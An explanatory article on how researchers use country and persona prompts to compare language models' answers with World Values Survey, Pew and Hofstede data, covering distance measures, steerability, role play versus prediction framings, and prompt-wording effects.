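# Country and persona prompts in cross-cultural surveys of language models' values

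## Value surveys, language models and the persona prompt

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. A country prompt is a persona prompt that names only a country, as in "You are a person from Kenya". Researchers add these prompts before questions from human value surveys and compare the model's answers with the answers people in the named country gave. They want to know which values a model expresses and whether a user can shift them, and some hope that a model can stand in for human respondents. Such a study needs a survey with published results by country, a way to get answers from the model, and a measure of how much the two sets of answers differ.

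### The surveys

Most of the human data come from the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic programme that has questioned national samples since 1981. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* reports that it covers over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. The questionnaire has nearly 300 items on religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. In one, the interviewer asks people whether, "taking all things together", they are very happy, rather happy, not very happy or not at all happy.

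The European Values Study is a sister programme that shares many of these questions. The Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) combine the two programmes' data in one file, without new fieldwork. The file contains 666,907 cases from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022*.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys, which deal more with current affairs than with lasting values. For example, its *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* (2026) gives the shares of people with a favorable or unfavorable opinion of NATO. The 2026 round covered 37 countries. According to Pew's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026), interviewers reached people by telephone, face to face and online.

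Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, developed the Values Survey Module (VSM) from survey data on employees of a large international company. Its current version has 24 questions, and simple formulas turn the answers into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and rate its features from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

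The VSM fits language models less well than its popularity in this research suggests. *Values Survey Module*, the page of instructions on Hofstede's website, allows only comparisons of matched samples from two or more societies, not studies of a single group. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021) points out that the published country scores come from the original questionnaire, not its revisions. A researcher who compares a model's score on the 2013 version with a published score is therefore using two different questionnaires as well as two kinds of respondent. Differences between countries are safer to compare than absolute scores.

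### The cultural map

Many model studies summarise the WVS with the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which plots each country as a point. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) explains the map's axes through economic history. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in agrarian societies emphasise religion, national pride and obedience, and industrialisation tends to weaken all three. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, such as order and economic security, to self-expression values, such as trust, tolerance and taking part in public life. Inglehart and Welzel argue that growing up in prosperity moves people toward self-expression values.

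Ten survey items place a country on the map, five for each axis, as the list in *Inglehart’s values* shows.

| Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| Importance of God in one's life | Happiness |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
| Pride in one's nationality | Trust in other people |
| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Having signed a petition, or being willing to |
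| Autonomy index: which qualities children should learn, such as obedience or independence | Post-materialist index: which national goals come first, such as order or free speech |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a study that they later revised to cover GPT-4o, rebuilt the map from IVS data and describe each step. They first standardised every item, which means subtracting the item's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale does not outweigh a four-point one. A principal component analysis then found the weighted sums of the ten items that capture the most variation between respondents, and a rotation lined these sums up with the two axes. Each respondent gets two scores, PC1 and PC2, which the researchers rescaled by the WVS's own formulas:

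horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's point is the average over its respondents in each survey year, then averaged over its survey years. Five countries dropped out because their data had no valid answers to at least one of the ten items, which left 107.

Tao and colleagues placed each model on the map by treating it as one more respondent and applying the same standardisation, weights and formulas to its ten answers. They measured cultural distance as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point. This measure is easy to read, but it reduces ten answers to two numbers, so two models can differ on several items and still have the same position. In this reconstruction, the two components explain 39 percent of the variation among individual respondents, so the map is a much poorer guide to individuals than to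 countries.

### Getting answers out of a model

Researchers usually turn each survey item into a multiple-choice prompt that contains the question, the numbered options, a line about who is answering, and an instruction to reply with a number only. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no country, group or person. The two prompts below, from Tao and colleagues, differ in a single phrase.

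| Part of the prompt | Default prompt | Country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are an average human being | "You are an average human being |
| Country | (nothing) | born in Thailand and living in Thailand |
| Task | responding to the following survey question." | responding to the following survey question." |
| Item | Happiness, from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) | The same |

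Even the default prompt contains the words "average human being", which are there to keep the model answering as a person. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a comparison of ten models in eleven languages, found that models given no perspective switch between answering as a person and answering as a machine. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure.

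The first of two common ways to record the reply uses the model's internal probabilities. Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A researcher can take the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a whole distribution from a single run. However, the most probable first token may not match the answer the model then writes, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites mismatch rates above 50 percent for some models. The method also doesn't work well for items where the respondent picks several things from a list.

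The other way is to let the model write its answer and to repeat the question. The results then depend partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer, so repeating an identical prompt adds little. Tao and colleagues used that setting and varied the wording instead, with ten versions of the opening line. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt twelve times, ten of them at temperature 1, and on average 87 percent of the replies matched the most common one. Those runs date from late 2024 and April 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Repeated answers to one prompt shouldn't be read as the answers of a population, because they show how consistently the model answers, not how much the people of a country disagree with one another.

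A model may refuse to answer or give an opinion that fits none of the options, which makes the reply unusable. In the same dataset, 93.5 percent of replies were valid. The questions with the fewest valid replies were about pride in one's country and how justifiable abortion is. Both belong to the traditional to secular-rational axis of the cultural map, so a model's missing answers can be mostly on that axis.

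A researcher can also ask the model how people in Thailand would answer (a prediction framing) instead of telling it to be one of them (the role-play framing in the table above).

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that a survey and a model produced the following answers to the happiness item. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Surveyed people | Model | People, running total | Model, running total |
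|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Very happy | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 Quite happy | 40% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 Not very happy | 20% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 Not at all happy | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The mean difference is the gap between the two average answers. The people average 2.1 and the model 2.0, so the difference is 0.1 on a four-point scale. By this measure the model looks nearly perfect, although it misses all of the very unhappy people and two thirds of the very happy ones.

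The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by two steps counts twice as much as moving it by one. On an ordered scale it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals, here 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.50, so respondents would have to move half a step on average. Some researchers divide the result by the length of the scale, here three steps, which gives 0.17 and makes items with different scales comparable.

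Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) works on the shares alone. One first averages the two distributions, option by option, which here gives 20, 60, 15 and 5 percent. With p for the people's share of an option, q for the model's share and m for the average of the two, the formula is

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The first sum comes to 0.125 and the second to 0.174, so the JSD is about 0.15. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which for the same data is 0.39. A reader who mixes up the two will think one model far worse than another when they are equal.

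JSD does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "very happy", a model that always chose "quite happy" and a model that always chose "not at all happy" would both have a JSD of 1, but their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 3. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better for ordered scales, although it assumes that all steps are equally large. JSD suits items without an order, such as a choice among national goals. Correlation across countries, also common in this literature, measures whether a model ranks countries roughly as the surveys do. It stays high even when all the model's answers are off by the same amount.

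### Why researchers name a country

One purpose of country and persona prompts is to test steerability, which is how far a prompt moves a model's answers from its default, whether or not they move toward the human data. Another is to correct a skew, since default answers have tended to resemble those of people in Western countries. Tao and colleagues propose the country prompt as a remedy for users, partly because prompting in the local language had not reliably brought answers closer to local survey data, and further training on local texts takes resources that few people have. Success here means better alignment with a country, meaning answers closer to those of the people surveyed there. The most ambitious purpose is simulation, in which the model's answers replace a person's. Researchers call such a stand-in a synthetic respondent, and the practice "silicon sampling". Simulated people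 would have to match real people both in their average answers and in how much they disagree with one another.

All of these uses confound three influences on the answer: the model's defaults, what it has learned about the group, and the effect of the instruction's wording. Suppose a model prompted to respond as a Thai person gives the answer "quite happy". It might have given the same answer with no country in the prompt, or it might have learned from its training text that Thais describe themselves this way. The extra phrase might also have shifted the answer toward a milder option. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier work in which even irrelevant added text changed models' answers. The answer's distance from the Thai survey data is the same in each case, so one score cannot separate the three influences. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about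 Thailand, and a bad score may result from false information about the country or from a default that the prompt failed to shift.

### The limits of the human data

Country is a rough stand-in for culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses it but calls it a "gross simplification", since values differ within a country and change over time. Inglehart and Welzel defend the use of national averages. On their map, the typical spread within a country is small compared with the differences between countries, and nationality explains more of the variation than education, income or sex. Their defence is persuasive for the deep-seated attitudes behind the map, on which countries barely move from one survey wave to the next (the correlations are 0.95 and 0.92 for the two axes). They do not extend it to opinions in general, most of which they regard as passing. A country's view of NATO, for example, can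 change, so a model study that relies on such items needs human data from about the right year.

Recent survey data are not always available. The seventh WVS wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with India added in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Interviewers have been conducting the eighth wave since January 2024. A researcher who tests a 2026 model against the seventh wave may be using answers that are nine years old. Pew Research Center has more recent data, since its interviews for *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) ran from February 8 to May 13, 2026.

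Translation adds another kind of error. The English WVS has an item on "having casual sex". *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that the German version refers to frequently changing partners and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage, so respondents in the three languages were judging different things. The VSM's translations come from volunteers, and *VSM 2013* states that Hofstede's site posts them "without quality control". People also have response styles, which are habits of using a scale that have little to do with the question. Some people favour the end points and others the middle, and these habits vary between countries.

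Two surveys of the same population usually differ somewhat, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match either one. Inglehart and Welzel compared 22 societies in which both the values surveys and the European Social Survey had asked how often people attend religious services. The shares answering "never" or "practically never" differed by 3.5 percentage points on average, about the size of ordinary sampling error. On a question like this, a model that comes within three or four points of the survey figure matches it about as closely as a second human survey would.

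## Deciding what to measure: default values, played roles or predictions

After picking a survey item, a researcher still has to decide which of the model's answers to study. For item q and country c, D(q) is the model's default answer, R(q,c) is its answer under a role-play framing, F(q,c) is its answer under a prediction framing (F stands for forecast), and H(q,c) represents the human answers from the survey. Each can be a single option or a distribution over the options. The distance between two of them, such as d(D,H), can be any of the measures described above.

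### What each comparison supports

| Comparison | Quantity | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| D to H | Default skew | Which countries' survey answers the default resembles |
| D to R | Steerability | How much the instruction changes the answers |
| R to H | Alignment under a persona | How closely the played role matches people in the country |
| F to H | Accuracy of the prediction | How well the model describes opinion in the country |
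| R to F | Gap between role and prediction | Whether the role fits the model's own description of the country |

A model's default answer to a survey item (D) may vary with the language of the prompt, but it does not depend on the country. Swedes and Egyptians answer many items differently, and on those items a single default can't be close to both. Default skew is therefore a pattern of distances across countries, and a large distance from one country is not in itself a fault in the model.

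Steerability and alignment are easy to confuse. Suppose that an item's scale runs from 0 to 1 and that people in some country average 0.5. Model A answers 0.8 by default and 0.2 when it plays a person from that country. Model B answers 0.5 both times. Model A is highly steerable, but it ends up as far from the people as it started. Model B ignores the country's name and matches the people perfectly. A study that reported only d(R,H) would credit Model B with a good picture of the country, although its default happened to be right already. The prompt's own contribution is the difference

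gain = d(D,H) − d(R,H)

which is positive when the prompt moves the answers toward the human data and negative when it moves them away. For both of these models it is zero.

A small d(R,H) also doesn't show how the model treats a user who names no country. Someone in Nairobi who asks for advice doesn't usually tell the model to be a Kenyan first, so the prompt lacks the instruction that produced R, and the reply will be closer to D. A company that wants to know what answers its Kenyan customers get should measure D, with prompts like the ones those customers write. A pollster estimating Kenyan opinion can ignore D and use whichever of R and F is closer to H.

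### The Russia example

An early study shows how much can depend on these distinctions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested one model made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. They gathered 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. They then scored its similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. There were three prompting conditions:

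- In the default condition, the model got the questions as the surveys had worded them.
- In the cross-national condition, the prompt also asked how someone from a named country would respond. Six countries took part.
- In the linguistic condition, the prompt named no country, but the question was in Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country, they became most similar to the answers from that country. Translation alone did not have this effect. Answers to questions in Russian still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

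A model's default answers can be more similar to one country's than to any other's and still be far from every country's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it in the surveys.

The best-known item asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent and put most of the rest (67.3 percent) on "depends on the situation". Under the Russia prompt, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 percent. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans surveyed chose that answer. The model went from 30 points below the Russian figure to 43 points above it, so the gain was negative even though steerability was very high. In its written explanation, the model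 referred to conservative Russian views, family values and Orthodox morality.

The prompt asked for a prediction of how someone from Russia would respond, but Durmus and colleagues describe it as prompting the model to answer as though it were from Russia, and they treat the difference from the default as a shift in the model's stated opinions. The condition therefore falls between role play and prediction. The model gave a probability of 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", the most common Russian answer, which 42.1 percent of Russians chose. It was wrong about the typical Russian as well as the spread of opinion, so the error can't be explained by the model reading "someone" as a single person and putting nearly all its probability on the most common answer. This is one striking item from a 2023 model, and on average across the questions the country prompt did bring the model's answers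 closer to those of the country's respondents.

### Role play against prediction

Later researchers often chose one of these framings without comparing it with the others. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, put them side by side. They gave 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for thirteen countries, in the language of the human interviews. In English, the three country prompts were:

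- "I am from Kenya." (the user's country)
- "Answer as if you are from Kenya." (role play)
- "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" (prediction)

A fourth prompt used the local language and named no country. The study has 21,008 rows, which works out to one answer for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. The researchers left out items on happiness, life satisfaction and the respondent's own health because these do not apply to a language model. This limits D in general, because a default answer about happiness may have no clear meaning, while a role-played or predicted one does.

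The next table lists each prompt's shift from the model's default answer in English and its gain as defined above. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
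| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 / −0.034 | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

The prediction prompt moved the answers furthest in all four models and brought them closest to the human data in three. It beat role play in all thirteen countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in eleven for Qwen, and in only seven for Claude, which is close to what chance would produce. The gains were small compared with the shifts. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 under the prediction prompt but came only 0.073 closer to the human data, closing about a fifth of the original gap.

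Part of the remaining gap could not have closed, because a single answer can't match a divided population. In the invented happiness data above, the best single answer is "quite happy", and it is still 0.23 away from the surveyed people on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is in English and most of the country prompts are not, so the shifts combine the effect of the country's name with the effect of the language. For GPT-5.4, the local language alone moved the answers about half as far as the prediction prompt did. Gemini left more questions unanswered under the prediction prompt (21 percent) than under role play (14 percent), so its gains under the two prompts are calculated from partly different questions.

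Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a model treats a role-play prompt as a request for its own answer with a hint about the country, whereas a prediction prompt is clearly about somebody else. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it cleanly, because every prompt, even the prediction prompt, ended with the instruction to "choose the closest option that best matches your view" when in doubt. The advantage of prediction might be larger without that line. Some models also do better under role play, such as YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a small Russian model, which had a gain of 0.020 for Russia under role play and 0.010 under prediction.

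Gains depended heavily on the topic of the question. Under the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's gain was 0.187 on religion and science. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions were harder for the models, and Qwen's answers on trust moved slightly away from the human data. Gains were small for countries whose values are already close to the models' defaults. GPT-5.4's gains were 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, while three of the four models had their largest gain for Jordan.

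None of this makes F a better measurement of R. On this evidence, prediction is the better starting point for estimating what people in Jordan think. Role play is the only way to learn how a model behaves when a game or a training exercise casts it as a Jordanian, however badly the result matches the survey.

### Users who don't name a country

Many users never write a country prompt. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, as most Japanese people would. The model had the local fact but didn't use it until the prompt mentioned Japan.

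They measured this difference in seven models of the GPT-4o generation, with questions about names, cities and cultural facts. Each question offered an American answer and a local one. The explicit version of a prompt was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The implicit version of that prompt was in Turkish and named no country. The share of local answers was usually more than ten percentage points higher with the explicit version, and 68 points higher for one small model in Bengali. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The gap was 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

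Explicit prompts, which mention the country, made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotypical, although the increase in similarity was slight for GPT-4o. Veselovsky and colleagues advise researchers to run both kinds of prompt, using explicit ones to test what a model is capable of and implicit ones to test what users are likely to get.

Their questions concern facts, so they have right answers in a way that a question about divorce does not. But the evidence on values points the same way. In the 2023 Anthropic study, one item asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, and 57 percent of surveyed Turks said it should. The model picked this majority view when asked how someone from Turkey would answer, but defended free speech when asked the same question in Turkish. The newer models in the 2026 comparison hardly did better.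 Their gains from the local language alone ranged from −0.034 to 0.012, so a user who simply writes in Hindi or Arabic should not expect answers closer to local opinion.

Mentioning a country in passing may not change much either. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Pourdavood (2026) turned 55 WVS items into requests for advice. The item on homosexuality, for example, became a message from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered each request once with no country named and once for each of twelve countries, after a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". The model then rated each answer on the survey's scale. A human coder checked 40 of these ratings and largely agreed with them.

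The country made almost no difference to the advice, though Claude adjusted its tone somewhat. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, and no single country had a statistically significant effect. For the eleven countries with survey data, the position changed in only 138 of 545 cases, and 60 percent of those changes were toward the country's average.

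This result doesn't measure the same quantity as the study by Tao and colleagues, whose country prompts moved GPT models closer to most countries' values. Tao and colleagues used role play, which gives R. Pourdavood told Claude where the user was and asked for advice, and a model that gives the same advice to a father in Cairo and a father in Stockholm may still be able to play either man. Whether it ought to advise them alike is a moral question that survey distances can't settle. In the 2026 comparison, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 "I am from" a country did produce a small gain of 0.018, but that study used survey questions in local languages and a later model, so its result is hard to compare directly with Pourdavood's.

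### Defaults and prompted values inside the model

If a persona prompt only strengthened or weakened a model's default values, a researcher could treat R as an adjusted version of D. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether it does by examining internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition, and several open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

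The models answered questions taken from real conversations, once without any special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise one of the ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For each condition the researchers then calculated

value vector = average activation (value expressed) − average activation (value not expressed)

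which gives a direction in the model's internal space. Adding such a vector to the activations pushes the model toward expressing the value. For any one value there are thus two vectors, an intrinsic one from the uninstructed responses and a prompted one from the instructed responses. If both kinds of expression worked in the same way, the two would point in the same direction.

The intrinsic and prompted vectors overlapped only in part. The researchers removed the shared component from each to see what the rest did. The part unique to the intrinsic vector made the wording of responses more varied, while the part unique to the prompted vector made the model follow instructions more strictly, even in tasks unrelated to values, such as translation.

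This suggests that a role-played survey answer can partly reflect obedience to the instruction as well as any values, and that D and R need to be measured separately. It might also help explain exaggerated answers like the one about Russia, though nobody has shown that. Han and colleagues used prompts that named values, not countries, and tested models much smaller than the ones most people use. It is therefore still an assumption that what they found with "you value tradition" also applies to "you are from Kenya".

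### Does a model have default values at all?

A more radical objection is that D does not exist. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model is more like a collection of perspectives than an individual with values of its own. Its training text comes from many people with different outlooks, and the perspective it expresses depends on the prompt. On this view, a prompt without a country is just one more context, and the answers to it represent the model's values no more than the answers to any other prompt do.

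If the argument is right, irrelevant context should change a model's answers. Kovač and colleagues tested this by giving an early version of GPT-3.5 Hofstede's VSM and a questionnaire on Schwartz's values after conversations about chess, poetry, grammar, history or jokes. In other runs, they put an encyclopedia paragraph about a style of music before each question or formatted the question as computer code. The conversation topics caused statistically significant changes in the scores on all ten of Schwartz's values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. They also report that these changes were larger than those people show over years of their lives.

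Evidence from later models is more mixed. Pourdavood also gave Claude Sonnet 4 the original survey questions, with and without an instruction to complete a survey and choose the option closest to its view. Without the instruction, refusals rose from 14.9 to 44.4 percent of replies. But on the 33 items that Claude answered under both conditions, its answers were nearly identical (correlation 0.98). With the instruction, Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 items that had several usable replies, even at temperature 1. These answers look like a stable default, though removing an instruction is a milder test than adding a conversation about jokes.

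This default also needs careful comparison with human data, because a single answer can reach the end of a scale much more easily than a national average can. On 31 of those 47 items, Claude's answer lay outside the range of the 90 countries' averages, and Pourdavood concludes that it holds positions that no human population holds. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, for example, while the highest national average was 9.02. But an average above 9 is possible only if some respondents chose 10, so some people do hold Claude's position, and the result shows only that no country holds it unanimously.

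Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced WVS items with everyday dilemmas that force a choice. For example, the model has to say whether a company should swap its religious holidays for elective ones, rather than rate the importance of religion. Three small open models were more secular-rational and more inclined to self-expression in the dilemmas than in direct questions. Some of the difference is due to bad data from the direct questions, since 40 percent of one model's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. The two forms also may not measure quite the same thing in people, since 65 Vietnamese respondents' survey answers matched their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten values.

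Answers to country prompts also depend on the form of the question, but only modestly. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) told GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It answered 72 questions with a bare number, by reasoning first, or with a longer text such as an editorial. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity to Chinese survey answers was 0.60 with bare numbers and 0.68 with reasoning. The differences for the other countries were about 0.05, with overlapping margins of error. In all three forms the match was best for the United States and Japan, worse for China and worst for India, so the ranking of countries was more reliable than any single score.

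Kovač and colleagues are right that no prompt is free of context, but it doesn't follow that the default is arbitrary. The default varies more in some models than in others, and a researcher can measure how much by asking for D in several neutral contexts and reporting the spread with the average. The spread also gives a baseline for judging steerability. If conversations about chess and grammar move a model's answers as far as the word "Kenya" does, the researcher can't conclude from the country prompt that the model responds to Kenya in particular.

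## Wording the prompt and ruling out chance effects

Even after a researcher has chosen between role play and prediction, two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 17 language models judge whether texts were toxic, hateful, positive, or for or against some position. The standard prompt asked how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate the text. Adding this profile changed up to 80 percent of a model's answers. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile the same changed up to 35 percent of answers, and between 2 and 14 percent for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

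A larger share of changed answers did not go with better predictions of the human labels, and no text got a new label from every model. These models are long out of date, but Beck and colleagues' advice to include a robustness check in every persona study still holds. Wording a prompt involves several separate choices, and each can shift the answers.

### Who is answering

The prompt can ask the model to answer as an average person or as one individual. An average person corresponds to the national average that many studies use as their human data, and the researcher doesn't have to invent any details. However, it's unclear what an average answer to "Have you signed a petition?" would be, and this wording can't show how much people disagree. Surveys question individuals, so the second wording is closer to how they work, but one individual says little about a country, and the researcher has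 to describe many different ones.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses two prompts. One asks for values "widely shared" in a culture and tells the model to avoid stereotypes. The other asks for one respondent with a given profile and adds that the profile doesn't determine the person's beliefs. The first ran up to 20 times per survey item at temperature 1.0, and the second ran once per profile at 0.2. A difference in the spread of their answers could therefore come from the temperature as well as the wording. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, list such settings among the confounds of demographic prompting.

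The persona can also take several grammatical forms. A second-person description ("You are a Kenyan woman") is short and leaves little doubt about the role. A first-person biography has room for more detail, but a chat model may treat "I was born in Kisumu" as the user's own introduction. Wedgwood and colleagues found that "I am from Kenya" moved all four models' answers less than "Answer as if you are from Kenya". An interview transcript avoids the ambiguity about who is speaking by showing an interviewer asking about nationality and an interviewee replying, and the model continues as the interviewee.

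Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts of 47 papers, reduced them to nine formats, and tested these on five open models with American race and gender groups. One task used 100 survey questions from Pew. For OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, the average Wasserstein distance from the real group's answers was 0.14 when the prompt used "You are" or "Think of" and stated the identity, and 0.12 when it used an interview format. The distance for random answers was 0.25, so the interview format had only a small advantage.

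It was larger when the models described themselves in character. Given English prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English. The interview format is therefore a reasonable first choice, although these results come from English prompts about American groups, not from country prompts.

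Some researchers now routinely test the form of the persona. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) ran all 23 of its models with a second, interview-style template. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for Lithuanian employees, varies how much of a profile it gives the model and adds a narrative version.

### Stating the nationality or implying it

Stating the country is unambiguous, but it may evoke stereotypes. A name such as "Ms. Hernandez" is a subtler cue, and Lutz and colleagues found that all five models used fewer stereotyped words in their self-descriptions when prompted with names. Names brought no such benefit on the survey questions, where the distance for OLMo-2-7B was 0.14 in every format that used them.

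Names are also unreliable signs of nationality, since many occur in several countries. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was chosen as typical of Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A researcher who wants answers for Kenya should therefore name Kenya in the prompt. A Kenyan name is better suited to studying how a model treats users it identifies as Kenyan.

Even a clearly stated nationality can change other attributes of a persona. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a case in which the prompt changed only the persona's attitude to risk, but the model's choice of phone-case colour also shifted. This did not violate the prompt, which had left the colour open. Similarly, "a person from Kenya" may differ from "a person from Sweden" in assumed age, religion and income. The researcher can fix these attributes for both countries, but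 has to give them definite values, because in that study stating a preference suppressed such side effects better than stating that the person had none.

### The answer options

Keeping the options in the survey's order matches what the human respondents saw, but a model may favour whichever option comes first. In a study with one fixed order, this bias will look like a value. Shuffling solves this for options without a natural order. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which compares models on Indian and American culture, ran its knowledge questions in all 24 possible orders of four options. A scale from "very important" to "not at all important" has only two sensible orders, so running both takes little compute.

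Numeric replies are the easiest to process, so *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asks for a bare number and defines each number in the prompt. Replies in words are harder to sort automatically, but they can reveal a misunderstanding. For example, a model that replies "4" on a scale where 1 means "very important" may have reversed the scale. A practical compromise is to use numbers for the main study and repeat some items with words.

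Offering a neutral answer can change the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of eleven countries. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that left it out. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality.

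A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option would hide, but the answer could also reflect an arbitrary way of breaking ties. If the model's answers will be compared with survey data, the model should get the same options as the human respondents.

Refusals need similar care. A prompt that forbids them produces complete data, but includes answers the model would not otherwise have given. If refusals are allowed, the data will have gaps, which can differ by country. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) noticed that the small model Mistral 7B answered readily as someone from the United States or Canada, but less readily as someone from Cuba, Jamaica or Papua New Guinea, when it often stated that it was an AI. If a researcher drops the refusals, the remaining questions are no longer the same for all countries, so the results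 should include each country's refusal rate.

### Format effects against a human yardstick

Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind this kind of research: that a model's cultural alignment stays stable when the format changes, that alignment on a few issues extends to others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model toward a culture. They used five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) and ran each query three times at temperature 0.

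For the stability test, they took 180 questions with four-point scales from Durmus and colleagues' collection. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for the option's text instead of its number. They then compared the shifts in the models' answers with the standard deviation between 15 countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model shifts by about this much if a third of its answers move one step in the same direction. Format changes often caused larger shifts than this, and all five models shifted significantly.

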